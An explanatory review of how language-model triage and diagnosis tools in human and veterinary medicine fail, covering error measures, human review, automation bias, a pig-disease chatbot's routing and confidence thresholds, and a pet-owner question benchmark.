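# Safety of language-model triage and diagnosis tools in veterinary and human medicine: how they fail and whether human review catches the errors

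## What triage tools do, how their errors are counted, and where a human can check

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Nurses on telephone lines have long done this by following written protocols, and online symptom checkers have done it with fixed rules that branch on each answer. Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can write replies to questions, now do it in free conversation. A user types that their chest hurts or that their dog has stopped eating, and the program replies with what may be wrong and how soon to see a doctor or vet.

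Some of these programs are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are built only for this purpose. The company Verily built its Personal Health Assistant for adults with symptoms. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one version. That version took in the user's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions and recent laboratory results, then asked clarifying questions (questions a tool asks before it answers) about the symptoms over several turns. It then gave a disposition, which is the course of action a tool advises. There were three possible dispositions: seek immediate medical care, arrange a non-urgent follow-up, or manage the symptoms at home and monitor them. Whenever the disposition was less urgent than immediate care, the tool also gave five possible conditions,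 advice for home care, tests to consider and the changes that should prompt the user to see a doctor sooner.

Diagnosis is the list of possible conditions, and triage is the recommended level of care. A tool can get one right and the other wrong. If it mistakes a burst appendix for a kidney stone but sends the patient to hospital at once, the diagnosis is wrong but the triage is right. If it lists a heart attack third and suggests an appointment next week, the list is defensible but the advice could kill the patient. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore score the two separately and treat triage as the more pressing safety question.

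Many tools use retrieval, which means the program searches a set of documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. The Cornell Feline Health Center's CatGPT, one of Chu's examples in *ChatGPT in veterinary medicine* (2024), retrieves passages from the center's website and from peer-reviewed papers. A tool may also use query routing, which sorts incoming questions by type and sends each to the part of the system that handles that type. A question can be misrouted, as when the system treats a description of a sick animal as a request for general facts.

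Neither addition guarantees that the program holds back when it should. In the 2025 opinion piece *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist*, Ruani argues that general chatbots answer even when caution or refusal would be safer, and that narrower tools can at least limit their scope.

### Counting the errors

Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the case needs. Over-triage is advice to seek more. The cost of under-triage falls on the patient and may be permanent: a stroke that waits until morning, a twisted stomach in a dog that waits until the practice opens. Over-triage costs a fee, a lost night and a place in the emergency queue that someone else needed. Most designers accept a good deal of the second to avoid the first. Verily's researchers set their limits before the test at under 5% for under-triage of urgent cases, under 15% for under-triage of non-urgent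 ones and under 30% for over-triage. They did not ask for zero, since nobody can examine a patient through a chat window. (The tool met the over-triage limit and missed the other two.)

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other, so neither rate is very informative alone. For example, a tool that sends every patient to hospital never under-triages, but it over-triages every patient who didn't need to go.

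An invented example shows the usual measures. One evening 100 dog owners write to a tool, and 10 of the dogs need a vet that night. The tool flags 12 dogs as urgent. Eight of those are urgent and four could have waited. It tells the owners of the other two urgent dogs to wait.

- Recall is the share of truly urgent cases that the tool flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of its urgent flags that are right: 8 of 12, or 67%.
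- Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Suppose the tool attached a confidence score of 90% to each of its 12 flags. A well-calibrated tool would then be right on about 11 of them. This one is right on eight, so it is overconfident.

The tool handled 94 of 100 dogs correctly, but a program that told every owner to wait would handle 90 correctly. The two missed dogs are 20% of the urgent cases and 2% of all cases, and either figure could appear in a paper as "the under-triage rate".

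Published error rates depend partly on how each study counts errors. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% in real-world studies, and the study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases with a potential for harm. All four studies in the review tested rule-based tools; no generative system met the review's criteria, which required real patients in primary care. Scoring rules also affect results for the newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a benchmark of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 matched the reference answer exactly 77.3% of the time, and its score rose to 88.7% when scorers also accepted near matches listed in advance.

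A panel usually decides the right answer for each case. Verily assigned five doctors to each written case, took the most common vote and resolved ties between levels of care towards the more urgent one. Some of the errors counted against the tool are therefore on cases where the doctors disagreed. Where the whole panel agreed, the tool under-triaged 1% of urgent cases, compared with 6.9% over the full set. This is probably partly because the tool fails mainly on hard cases and partly because hard cases have no single right answer.

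### When the patient is an animal

Vets speak of signs rather than symptoms because a symptom is something the patient reports, which an animal can't do. All the information a triage tool gets about an animal comes through an owner or farmer, who may have missed a sign or explained it away.

In *To see or not to see the vet*, Farrow, O'Neill and Packer (2026) gave UK dog owners short written cases (vignettes) and asked how soon each dog should see a vet. In 28.4% of responses, the owner chose a less urgent timeframe than a panel of vets had. They also describe how owners of flat-faced dogs hear laboured breathing every day and stop counting it as a problem, a habit vets call "normal for the breed". Other owners put a dog's reluctance to get out of bed down to age. An owner who thinks this way may never mention the sign in the chat, and a vet who later reviews the transcript cannot see what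 the owner left out.

The price of a visit changes the consequences of a triage error. A Briton pays nothing to see a family doctor, but a first consultation for a dog costs around £40 to £60, by the figures that Farrow and colleagues cite. When a tool over-triages a dog, the owner pays that bill and may then have less to spend when the dog is really ill. Owners may also be unable to afford to follow correct advice. When Gallup surveyed 933 US veterinarians in the autumn of 2025, 94% said that clients' finances sometimes or often prevent them from giving the care they recommend. In PetSmart Charities and Gallup's *New Study Finds More Than Half of U.S. Pet Parents Skip* (2025), 52% of owners said they had skipped or declined necessary care, and 71% of those gave financial reasons. A tool that only advises "see a vet tonight" therefore gives some users advice they can't act on.

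Vets also treat many species. *AI applications in veterinary digital health* (Polapragada, 2026) notes that differences between species and breeds make results hard to generalize, so a low error rate in spaniels is weak evidence about horses. Dogs were the subject of 13 of the 22 studies in that survey. Results on tidy test cases may also not hold for real notes. One veterinary system, AVA, predicted the disease with 91.4% accuracy on generated records and with 38.6% to 51.5% accuracy on real ones.

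On a farm, one sick animal may mean that others in the herd are infected. Disease surveillance relies on farmers because they see their animals often, and *Trust and professional relationships drive participation in passive cattle health surveillance*, a Dutch study, links under-reporting to later detection and larger outbreaks. Detection is already delayed before a farmer uses any software. In *Integrating behavioural science and epidemiology to improve early detection*, a study of swine influenza, respondents gave a median probability of 0.6 that a pig farmer would have noticed signs by day 10 of an outbreak. If a tool then tells the farmer to wait and see, the harm from under-triaging that one pig includes every animal it infects in the meantime.

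### Five places for a human

In human review, a person checks the tool's output and can change or reject it. The reviewer and the timing of the review vary widely between tools.

1. Nobody. The output triggers an action directly, such as a place in a queue, and no one reads it first.
2. Only the lay user. This is the position of anybody who asks a chatbot at home. The user can ignore the advice, but asked because they did not know the answer. In earlier studies that *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites, laypeople working from vignettes chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time.
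3. A professional who sees only escalated cases. Escalation means passing a case from the tool to a human professional, usually because the tool is unsure or because the case matches a rule.
4. A professional who sees every output before anyone uses it, as when a doctor approves a drafted reply to a patient.
5. A professional who watches live and can interrupt.

Engineers have their own names for some of these arrangements. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, call the fourth "human-in-the-loop". They use "human-on-the-loop" for a system that acts first while staff check selected cases afterwards, which covers much of the third. By their definition, a patient using a chatbot alone has no human in the loop, because they count only health-system staff as the human. They also describe silent deployment, which tests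 a tool before patients depend on it by running it in the background without anyone using its output.

It is tempting to rank the five by how much the professional sees. A little arithmetic shows why that is too simple. Let e be the share of the tool's answers that are harmful, r the chance that a harmful answer reaches a reviewer, d the chance that the reviewer notices the error, and c the chance that the correction is right. A harmful answer is put right only if all three steps succeed, so the share of answers that are harmful and get through is

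e × (1 − r·d·c)

If e = 4%, r = 0.5, d = 0.6 and c = 0.9 (illustrative values, not taken from any study), then r·d·c = 0.27. Review stops 27% of the harmful answers, and 2.92% of all answers still get through as harmful ones. If the reviewer sees every answer, r = 1 and that figure falls to 1.84%. Almost half of the harmful answers still get through, mainly because the reviewer misses four in ten of them.

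The formula also shows where each arrangement is weak. When nobody checks, r is zero. It is 1 when the lay user checks, but d may then be very low. Escalation depends on r, the chance that a *harmful* answer reaches a reviewer. This can be far lower than the share of all cases the tool escalates if the tool is poorly calibrated and gives harmful answers high confidence scores. In the example of the 12 dogs, the tool scored each of its four false alarms at 90%, so none of them would reach a vet if it escalated only answers scored below 70%.

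In live supervision, c becomes the difficult term, because the supervisor has to step in before the patient acts on the advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, say that error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can spot them and whether the available interventions work. In the formula, d covers the first two and c the third. They also warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes someone responsible for the output without giving them the means to change it.

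### Why reviewers miss things

The formula treats d as a fixed number, but d depends on how people work and varies. The best-known influence on it is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The size of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result.

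Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*), takes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's slow decline because "the system did not flag anything". Under-triage can lead to both errors because it reassures the clinician. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal.

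The same paper describes automation complacency, in which people catch the fewest errors when the system is usually right, when they are juggling several tasks and when they are near the end of a shift. Improving a model can therefore reduce harm by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a better model halves e from 4% to 2%, and reviewers relax because they see fewer errors, so d drops from 0.6 to 0.3. With r = 1 and c = 0.9 as before, the rate of errors that get through falls from 1.84% to 1.46%, so patients see only about a fifth less harm. High volume also weakens review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that decays into rubber-stamping when the queue is long.

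Sánchez thinks it plausible, though untested, that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes people more inclined to accept a wrong answer. Sánchez also suggests that a diagnosis takes a lot of work to check. A radiologist can look again at the spot a program has marked on a scan, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A reviewer with thirty seconds per message is unlikely to go through that reasoning.

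Reviewers can also overrule sound answers, which the formula leaves out. After weeks of false alarms, for example, a nurse may dismiss a true alert by reflex, a habit known as alert fatigue. With r = 1, the reviewer reads 96 sound answers for every 4 harmful ones, so even a small rate of bad corrections adds up. If the reviewer turned one sound answer in fifty into a harmful one, that would add 1.92 percentage points to the 1.84% and bring the total to 3.76%, barely below the 4% without review. Counting only the errors a reviewer catches would hide this harm, since, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error.

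A hospital's ordinary logs record none of these quantities. Poursoltan and colleagues note that when clinicians change very little in a model's drafts, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be reading them closely. To tell the two apart, someone has to determine independently which drafts were wrong.

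## A pig-disease assistant that sorts questions before answering them

Many pig farms have no vet nearby, so whoever finds the sick animals may have to decide alone what to do. *When Pigs Get Sick* (Mairittha, Sawanglok and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that the technology company AXONS built to help in this situation. It is meant for vets, animal health workers and the people who look after the pigs. The project grew out of a pitch at an event that Charoen Pokphand Foods (CPF), a Thai food company, organised.

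The system covers four viral diseases: African swine fever, which kills most of the pigs it infects; porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), which causes abortions and breathing trouble; porcine epidemic diarrhoea; and foot-and-mouth disease. It sorts questions before answering them and can escalate to a vet, but a sorting mistake can prevent the escalation.

### Four classes and one choice

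The program first sorts each message into one of four classes.

- Knowledge: a request for facts about vaccines, medicines or farm hygiene, for example. The system searches its documents and answers straight away.
- Diagnostic: a description of signs in pigs. The system asks about the signs and then scores the diseases.
- To be clarified: a message too vague to place. The system asks for more detail.
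- General: greetings, off-topic remarks and farm questions that have nothing to do with disease.

A classifier estimates the probability of each class c given the query q, and the system takes the most probable one:

ĉ = argmax P(c | q)

Suppose a message scores 0.46 for "knowledge", 0.44 for "diagnostic", 0.06 for "to be clarified" and 0.04 for "general" (invented numbers). The system files it under "knowledge" and then handles it the same way as a message that scored 0.96 for "knowledge".

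### Three rounds of questions

A diagnostic message starts an interview of at most three exchanges. The system first asks about the general picture (deaths, age group, ventilation, recent weather), then about what the farmer can see from outside (skin colour, discharge, odd behaviour), and finally about specific clusters of signs such as coughing, diarrhoea, tremors or stillbirths. It can skip ahead if the farmer gives precise details early, and it can go back for a missing fact if any exchanges remain. After the third exchange, or sooner if the farmer has nothing to add, it makes a prediction from the information it has.

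Mairittha and colleagues illustrate this with a sample conversation. A farmer reports that many pigs from one source have died, then adds that pigs have red bodies and purple ears. The system asks how many are affected and how old they are, but the farmer has no more information. It then summarises the signs and asks the farmer to confirm them. The summary includes respiratory signs, which the farmer never mentions in the printed messages, but the farmer confirms it anyway. The system replies that all four diseases are unlikely, that there is a small chance of African swine fever, and that the farmer should consult a vet. Deaths across a group, reddened skin and purple ears are textbook signs of African swine fever, so it is odd that the reply starts by calling the disease unlikely. The advice to consult a vet is right, as is the warning that follows against cutting open a carcass on the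 farm.

Interviews of this kind also depend on the program understanding the replies. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025), which concerns a chatbot for human patients, lists some that its program got wrong. It treated a one-word answer to a two-part question as off-topic, and it stumbled over a reply that began with "No" but confirmed what the question had asked. (Vague wording in human medicine has a section of its own below.)

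### Adding up the confidence

Once the interview ends, several disease agents, which are components that each make their own assessment, score the possible diseases. The system combines their scores into a weighted sum. For a disease D,

C(D) = α₁p₁(D) + α₂p₂(D) + … + αₙpₙ(D)

where pᵢ(D) is agent i's confidence that the pigs have D, and αᵢ is the weight that the system gives to this agent, typically for its expertise or reliability. Mairittha and colleagues don't publish the weights.

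The system sorts the total into four confidence tiers. A total of 0.75 or above is "very high", and the system prioritizes the prediction for action. Totals from 0.624 up to 0.75 are "high", though the prediction may need further validation. Totals from 0.375 up to 0.624 are "medium", and the system advises further assessment. Anything below 0.375 is "low", and the system flags the prediction for verification.

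The system names a disease only if at least one reaches a separate threshold, τ. Otherwise, it labels the case out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases it can handle, and escalates it. It then either alerts a vet to review the case or recommends further tests, such as blood samples, before anyone settles on a diagnosis. The paper gives 0.375 and 0.75 as example values of τ, "depending on usage context".

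The choice between those two values matters a lot. Take three agents with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that give African swine fever scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 (again invented). Then

C(D) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.71

Changing τ can change the system's result for the same pigs and the same evidence. At 0.375, the system reports African swine fever with high confidence. At 0.75, it names no disease and escalates the case, provided no other disease scores higher.

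The sum also doesn't show whether the agents disagreed, which a vet would probably want to know. Three agents that each scored the disease at 0.71 would produce the same total as these three, one of which rated the disease less likely than not.

### Which way the routing errors run

Vets put together a test set of 461 queries for the classifier. Mairittha and colleagues report where each one went:

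| Correct class | Sent to general | Sent to knowledge | Sent to diagnosis | Sent to clarification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 301 | 5 | 6 | 318 |
| Diagnostic | 0 | 2 | 82 | 1 | 85 |
| To be clarified | 2 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 34 |

The classifier got 439 right, or 95.23%. But the 22 errors differ a great deal in what they could cost.

Seventeen of the misrouted questions are knowledge queries, and most of these errors waste time. The six sent to general could end in a polite refusal. For example, a user typed "DLD for Agita", meaning Thailand's Department of Livestock Development, and the system answered that it could not provide information on the topic. The researchers suggest it may have read DLD as "Digital Learning Development". Other queries, such as the single word "Ratio", would have been unclear to a person too. The eleven sent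 to diagnosis or clarification led to questions the user may not have needed to answer.

The three errors on diagnostic queries matter more. The system sent one query to clarification, where it can easily recover by asking the farmer what they mean. It sent the other two to knowledge, so people describing sick pigs got answers from the document search, with no interview and no disease score. This happened in 2 of 85 queries, or 2.4%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%.

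The reported accuracy depends heavily on the mix of questions, and 69% of the test queries ask for knowledge. Real users may ask about symptoms far more often. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), two thirds of human patients' messages to a chatbot (795 of 1,192) were symptom inquiries, and the mix may differ again for pet owners. In the pig test, 4 in every 1,000 messages described sick pigs but were sent to the document search. If two thirds of farmers' messages described signs, the same 2.4% error rate on those messages would send 16 in every 1,000 to the wrong place.

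An average can also obscure the failures of a much worse router. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tested a keyword-based router for questions about hospital records. The router was right 68% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time on questions that needed a special route. Its other correct results came from questions for which the default route was fine.

A router could take account of the unequal costs instead of always choosing the most probable class. Suppose that sending a description of sick pigs to the document search does 20 times as much harm as asking an unnecessary question. The system should then ask whenever

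20 × P(diagnostic) > P(knowledge)

The assistant would ask a question about a message with probabilities of 0.90 for knowledge and 0.06 for diagnostic, because 1.2 is more than 0.9. It would certainly ask one about the near-tie from earlier. People who only want a vaccination schedule would answer more pointless questions, but that seems acceptable on a farm where foot-and-mouth disease is possible.

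### The bloody-stool query

One of the 22 errors looks more like a mistake in the vets' labels than in the system's response. A user reported seeing dark stool and stool with blood, and asked, "What injection should I use?" The system asked whether they wanted information on diagnosing the problem or on treating it. The vets had labelled the user's message a knowledge query, so the system was marked wrong for asking its question. Mairittha and colleagues say that such mistakes are not always critical but add "unnecessary friction".

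The label has some merit. The user asked about a medicine, and some users are vets who may already have examined the pigs and want only a product or a dose. The vets who wrote the test also know better than most people how farm staff phrase questions.

Still, the message contains two signs of illness but no diagnosis. Blood in a pig's dung can come from a bacterial infection of the gut, a stomach ulcer or African swine fever, among other causes. An antibiotic may cure the infection but will not heal an ulcer, and no injection treats African swine fever. Anyone who answers the question as asked has to assume a cause.

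In another of the paper's examples, the knowledge route handled a similar request, for the group of drugs that treats black diarrhoea in pigs. The system recommended tiamulin, but the reference answer was lincomycin and spectinomycin, so the reply scored 0.5 out of 5. The researchers object that tiamulin is also a valid treatment, and they may well be right. But both answers name a drug for a sign that has several possible causes.

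"To be clarified" would therefore be the better label for the bloody-stool query. Changing the label would raise the classifier's score by one, to 440 of 461. The bigger concern is that developers who tune the system to match the existing label would train it to stop asking a question it should ask.

The clarifying question could be better. A user who wants an injection will presumably answer "treating", and the system will still have no information on how many pigs are ill, how old they are or whether any have died. The diagnostic interview covers all three.

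A similar doubt applies to one of the five knowledge queries that went to diagnosis, "Are the breeding pigs infected with African Swine Fever?" As printed, the question is about particular animals, so a few questions about their signs would be a sensible reply. But it may have been meant as a general question about whether breeding pigs can catch the disease.

### Four diseases that share a fever

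Mairittha and colleagues tested the diagnosis stage separately, on 32 cases that vets had put together. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system got 29 right (90.63%). It got 28 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 27 with OpenAI's o1-mini. The best and worst models differed by two cases, which is too few to rank the three. The GPT-4o result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 75% to 98%.

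The scoring was also generous, because a case counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top two. There were only five possible answers, the four diseases and "out-of-distribution", so picking two at random would succeed 40% of the time.

GPT-4o made three errors, all on PRRS, where it got 11 of 14 right. One description the system got wrong listed abortions in sows, more stillborn and mummified fetuses, respiratory signs, high fever, red skin, loss of appetite and diarrhoea. PRRS is named for its reproductive and respiratory signs, but the system ranked it below both African swine fever and out-of-distribution. The researchers attribute this to the system giving too much weight to fever and redness.

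A sign helps to separate two diseases only if it is more common in one than in the other. Suppose fever occurs in 90% of African swine fever outbreaks and 85% of PRRS outbreaks (all percentages here are invented). Observing fever then multiplies the odds in favour of African swine fever by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, which barely changes them. If a wave of abortions occurs in 60% of PRRS outbreaks and 15% of African swine fever outbreaks, observing one multiplies the odds in favour of PRRS by four. A system that matches descriptions by the number of signs they share will mistakenly treat the fever and the abortions as equally informative.

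All three models also identified foot-and-mouth disease in only 3 of 6 cases in the AI-written validation set, although GPT-4o identified all 7 in the vets' test. In some of the missed cases, the signs were too general and the system labelled the case out-of-distribution. In others it answered African swine fever, probably because the two diseases share signs such as lethargy and sudden death.

Counting these errors equally hides the difference in their consequences. If the system labels a PRRS outbreak out-of-distribution, that counts as an error, but the case should still go to a vet or a laboratory. If it instead reports African swine fever with high confidence, the farm faces a false alarm about one of the pig industry's most feared diseases, and nothing prompts the system to escalate the case.

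All three models date from 2024 and are several generations behind current ones. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes in sorting and diagnosis, but it would not change which messages the system can escalate.

### Which errors could reach a vet

If the system sends a description of sick pigs to the document search, no reviewer will see a harmful answer, so r in the earlier formula is zero. Escalation depends on C(D), which the system calculates only after it has classified a message as diagnostic. As a safeguard, the knowledge route calls the language model again if a reply is unsatisfactory, waiting longer each time. Mairittha and colleagues don't explain how the program recognises an unsatisfactory reply, and no person is involved. The farmer is unlikely to notice anything wrong because the replies read well. On the vets' disease questions, they averaged 4.52 out of 5 for coherence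 and 3.84 for accuracy.

For messages that reach diagnosis, r depends on whether wrong diagnoses get low confidence scores. Mairittha and colleagues call GPT-4o's confidence "well-calibrated", but they plot it only for correct predictions. A model that was 80% confident in every prediction, right or wrong, could produce the same plot. They also don't report how many of the 32 cases would have gone to a vet at either threshold.

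Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, report the kind of measurement missing here, for a program that diagnosed 546 emergency hospital admissions. At a confidence threshold of 0.70, the program kept about half of the cases and flagged the rest for a clinician. It made 71 wrong diagnoses and flagged 67 of them, so r, the share of errors flagged, was 94%. It kept the other 4 with high confidence. Clinicians would have had to read 277 cases, most of them correctly diagnosed, to find the 67 errors. A company that built its tool because vets are scarce might struggle to have vets read half the cases.

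A confidence score can also fail completely. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) studied small models that answer questions about medical images and rate their own confidence. At a low threshold, one of these models flagged 0.1% of its answers and caught practically none of its errors. After the researchers retrained it to match its confidence to its accuracy, it flagged 10.6% and caught 49.8% of its errors on the kind of question it had trained on. But even after retraining, its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones on the hardest and least familiar set, which is a problem on a farm, where a vet most needs to see the unfamiliar cases.

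Confidence scores can also be too low. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a study of classifying patients' treatment histories, estimates based on a model's stated confidence were too high for the number of errors left among unreviewed patients. Reviewers who relied on them to judge when the remaining error was below 5% would have read 84% of the cases, when 63% was enough.

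The pig system should escalate any disease outside its four, so cases of other diseases test the safeguard most directly. The vets' test set contains only one such case, so it is very weak evidence that all three models got it right. The AI-written validation set has 30, of which Gemini recognised all 30, GPT-4o 28 and o1-mini 24. This is better evidence, although AI-written cases of unfamiliar pig diseases may be more clear-cut than real ones. The top-two rule may also inflate these figures, since "out-of-distribution" in second place would count as a success even if the system went on to report the disease in first place.

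Nobody measured how often the vets noticed an error (d) or corrected it properly (c). Mairittha and colleagues don't report how many cases the vets received, how soon the vets replied or how many errors they corrected. When the system recommends tests instead of alerting a vet, a professional sees the case only if the farmer acts on the advice.

A fixed rule about missing facts might do better than a confidence score. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a language model that gave a medical diagnosis without laboratory results and with a confidence of 0.7, which the pig system would count as "high". A simple rule that checked whether the necessary information was present caught all three overconfident answers of this kind, including one that a human reviewer had missed. The researchers had adjusted the rule beforehand and tried it on only about 20 cases, so the idea is promising but has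 little evidence yet.

### A goat assistant and a farm camera

*Towards an AI-based knowledge assistant for goat farmers based on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Han, Liu and Norton, 2025) describes an assistant with a rule of this sort built into the conversation. Specialists drew five decision trees for problems such as diarrhoea, and the researchers turned each path through the trees into text. The assistant gives a diagnosis only when it has every fact on a path. If a farmer writes only that a lamb has diarrhoea, the assistant asks how severe it is, how long it has lasted and what other signs there are. The pig system would make a prediction after three exchanges even if facts were missing, but the goat assistant keeps asking, so a farmer who doesn't know the answer never gets a diagnosis.

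However, the assistant has to ask the right questions, and in the sample dialogues it sometimes doesn't. The researchers label one of the missing facts "age at onset", but the assistant asks how long the animal has been ill. These are different facts, since a two-week-old lamb that fell ill this morning is a different case from an older lamb that has been ill for two weeks. The message "My lamb has diarrhea for two weeks" also appears twice with different replies, only one of which asks about severity.

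Adding the decision trees raised accuracy from almost nothing to 87.03% on questions drawn from those same trees. The full system scored 84.22% on 86 new questions from specialists, 15 of them about disease. The score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference text, so a reply that matches except for one wrong drug name could pass. Han and colleagues examined 16 repeated errors and found that half were omissions of key facts. The system searches the web when confidence in the document search is low, and no vet is involved at any point.

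*VetClaw* (Hasan, AlSobeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a work-in-progress system that puts its checks outside the model. A small computer with a camera photographs an animal and sends the picture, with any description of the signs, to a model on a server. Fixed rules then check the model's reply. Low confidence, urgent signs, or a conflict between the picture and the description can lead to another attempt, a follow-up or human review. The rule about urgent signs is the most useful addition, because it can stop an answer even when the model is confident. If the pig assistant applied a similar rule to every incoming message before sorting it, a description of dying animals could still reach a vet even if it was sorted wrongly.

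We don't know whether VetClaw's rules work, because Hasan and colleagues leave evaluation of the rules and validation by vets to future work. The models they tested were right 32% to 52% of the time from pictures alone and 69% to 100% of the time from written descriptions alone. The 100% score came from choosing among four skin diseases in dogs. The descriptions probably gave the answers away, a risk the researchers acknowledge, and real owners and farmers won't write such helpful ones.

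### What CPF did next

No later evaluation of the AXONS system appears to have been published, but CPF has continued to build similar tools. CPF's *Intelligent Diagnostic Application* describes software that checks images for signs of two bacterial lung infections. porciNews' *CP Vietnam adopts AI for its integrated feed-farm-food value chain* reports plans for disease consultation systems for livestock farmers in Vietnam.

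CPF's Thai operations also have a pig chatbot called MooD. CPF's *MooD Chatbot for Swine Health* lists diseases, treatment protocols and medicines among the chatbot's topics. CPF does not say whether MooD was developed from the AXONS system, and it gives no error rates.

The guidelines in CPF's *MooD (Swine Chatbot)* are stricter than a confidence threshold because cases that concern animal health or carry a high risk "must be forwarded to an expert". Taken literally, this rule covers almost every message about a sick pig, including the one about bloody stool, whatever its confidence score. But the software or its user still has to recognise that a question about an injection is also a report of a sick animal.

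## Chatbots for pet and horse owners

CPF's guidelines at least require someone to forward a case about a sick pig to an expert, but when a dog owner asks ChatGPT about a limp, only the owner reads the reply. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, warned in June 2026 against using AI as a substitute for a vet, and Qué!'s *La RSPCA alerta* (2026) reports that 10% of owners already do so. Horse & Hound's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok are not a substitute for calling the vet* gives horse owners the same warning.

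Most published data are about whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a vet's. Far fewer tests measure whether the chatbot sends the right animals to a clinic, and those tests are small.

### What owners ask, and how PetQA marks the answers

*PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from Naver Knowledge iN, a South Korean website where the public posts questions and verified vets answer some of them. The text part of the test has 2,000 questions, 1,672 about dogs and 328 about cats. Students sorted the questions by what the owner seemed to want: a diagnosis (1,231), information about treatment (377), general knowledge (221), or something else, such as what a clinic charges (171). Most of these owners therefore had a sick animal, whereas 69% of the queries in the pig assistant's test were requests for facts.

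Eighteen models answered the questions, and two language models marked the answers. The marking produced two scores that matter here, factuality and helpfulness.

For factuality, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is also one of the eighteen models tested, splits the vet's answer and the chatbot's answer into single statements, which the researchers call facts. It then checks each list against the other answer. Precision (P) is the share of the chatbot's facts that the vet's answer supports, and recall (R) is the share of the vet's facts that the chatbot's answer covers. The score for one question combines them:

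F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In a made-up example, a vet's answer about a thirsty old dog contains four facts and a chatbot's contains ten. The chatbot covers three of the vet's four facts, so recall (R) is 0.75. The vet's answer supports five of the chatbot's ten, so precision (P) is 0.5. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.6. The factuality score is the average F1 over all the questions.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did best, with 0.569. On average, the vet's answer supported 53.5% of its facts, and it covered 67.8% of the vet's.

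OpenAI's GPT-4o rates the helpfulness of each chatbot answer from 1 to 5, based on relevance and informativeness. It has access to the question and the answer but not to what the vet wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 4.92, and GPT-4.1 scored 4.88.

### Near-perfect helpfulness, whatever the diagnosis

A model scored 0.57 out of 1 for agreeing with a vet and 4.9 out of 5 for being helpful. The two scores use different scales and different judges, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the model writes well but is often wrong.

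A comparison within one model's answers is better evidence. Kim and colleagues took 694 diagnosis questions for which they had a record of the condition the vet named, and checked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer mentioned it. In 510 answers there was at least a partial match. In the other 184 there was none. The average helpfulness was 4.947 for the answers with a match and 4.929 for those without. In other words, the judge gave almost full marks whether or not the chatbot named the vet's diagnosis. (The check compared strings of text, so some of the 184 may name the right condition in other words.)

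When the researchers trained one open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, on the vets' answers, its factuality score on text questions, which measures agreement with the vets, stayed at 0.513, but its helpfulness score fell from 4.87 to 2.88. Retraining had probably changed the model's style. In a sample of its answers to questions with photos, the researchers found that the answers had become shorter, more generic and more cautious. Long explanations apparently earn higher helpfulness scores, and vets answering questions online don't always write them.

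The score measures agreement with one vet's short answer, so 0.569 doesn't mean "43% false". A correct warning that the vet left out counts as unsupported and lowers the chatbot's score. Precision was lower than recall in 26 of 29 comparisons, which is consistent with the models writing more than the vets did. Nobody scored a second vet's answers in the same way, so we don't know what a competent human would get.

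A veterinary expert checked 100 of the vets' answers and judged only 85 correct, so a chatbot sometimes loses marks for a correct answer because the vet's was wrong. The automatic judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.41 for factuality and 0.23 for helpfulness, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The best-scoring models date from 2025, and the researchers turned off extended reasoning in those that offer it. Current models are much stronger and probably make fewer mistakes, but this benchmark might not show it. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's helpfulness score rose from 4.43 to 4.78, but its factuality score fell from 0.530 to 0.504. The drop in factuality could mean that the model made more errors, or just that it gave more facts that the vet hadn't written down.

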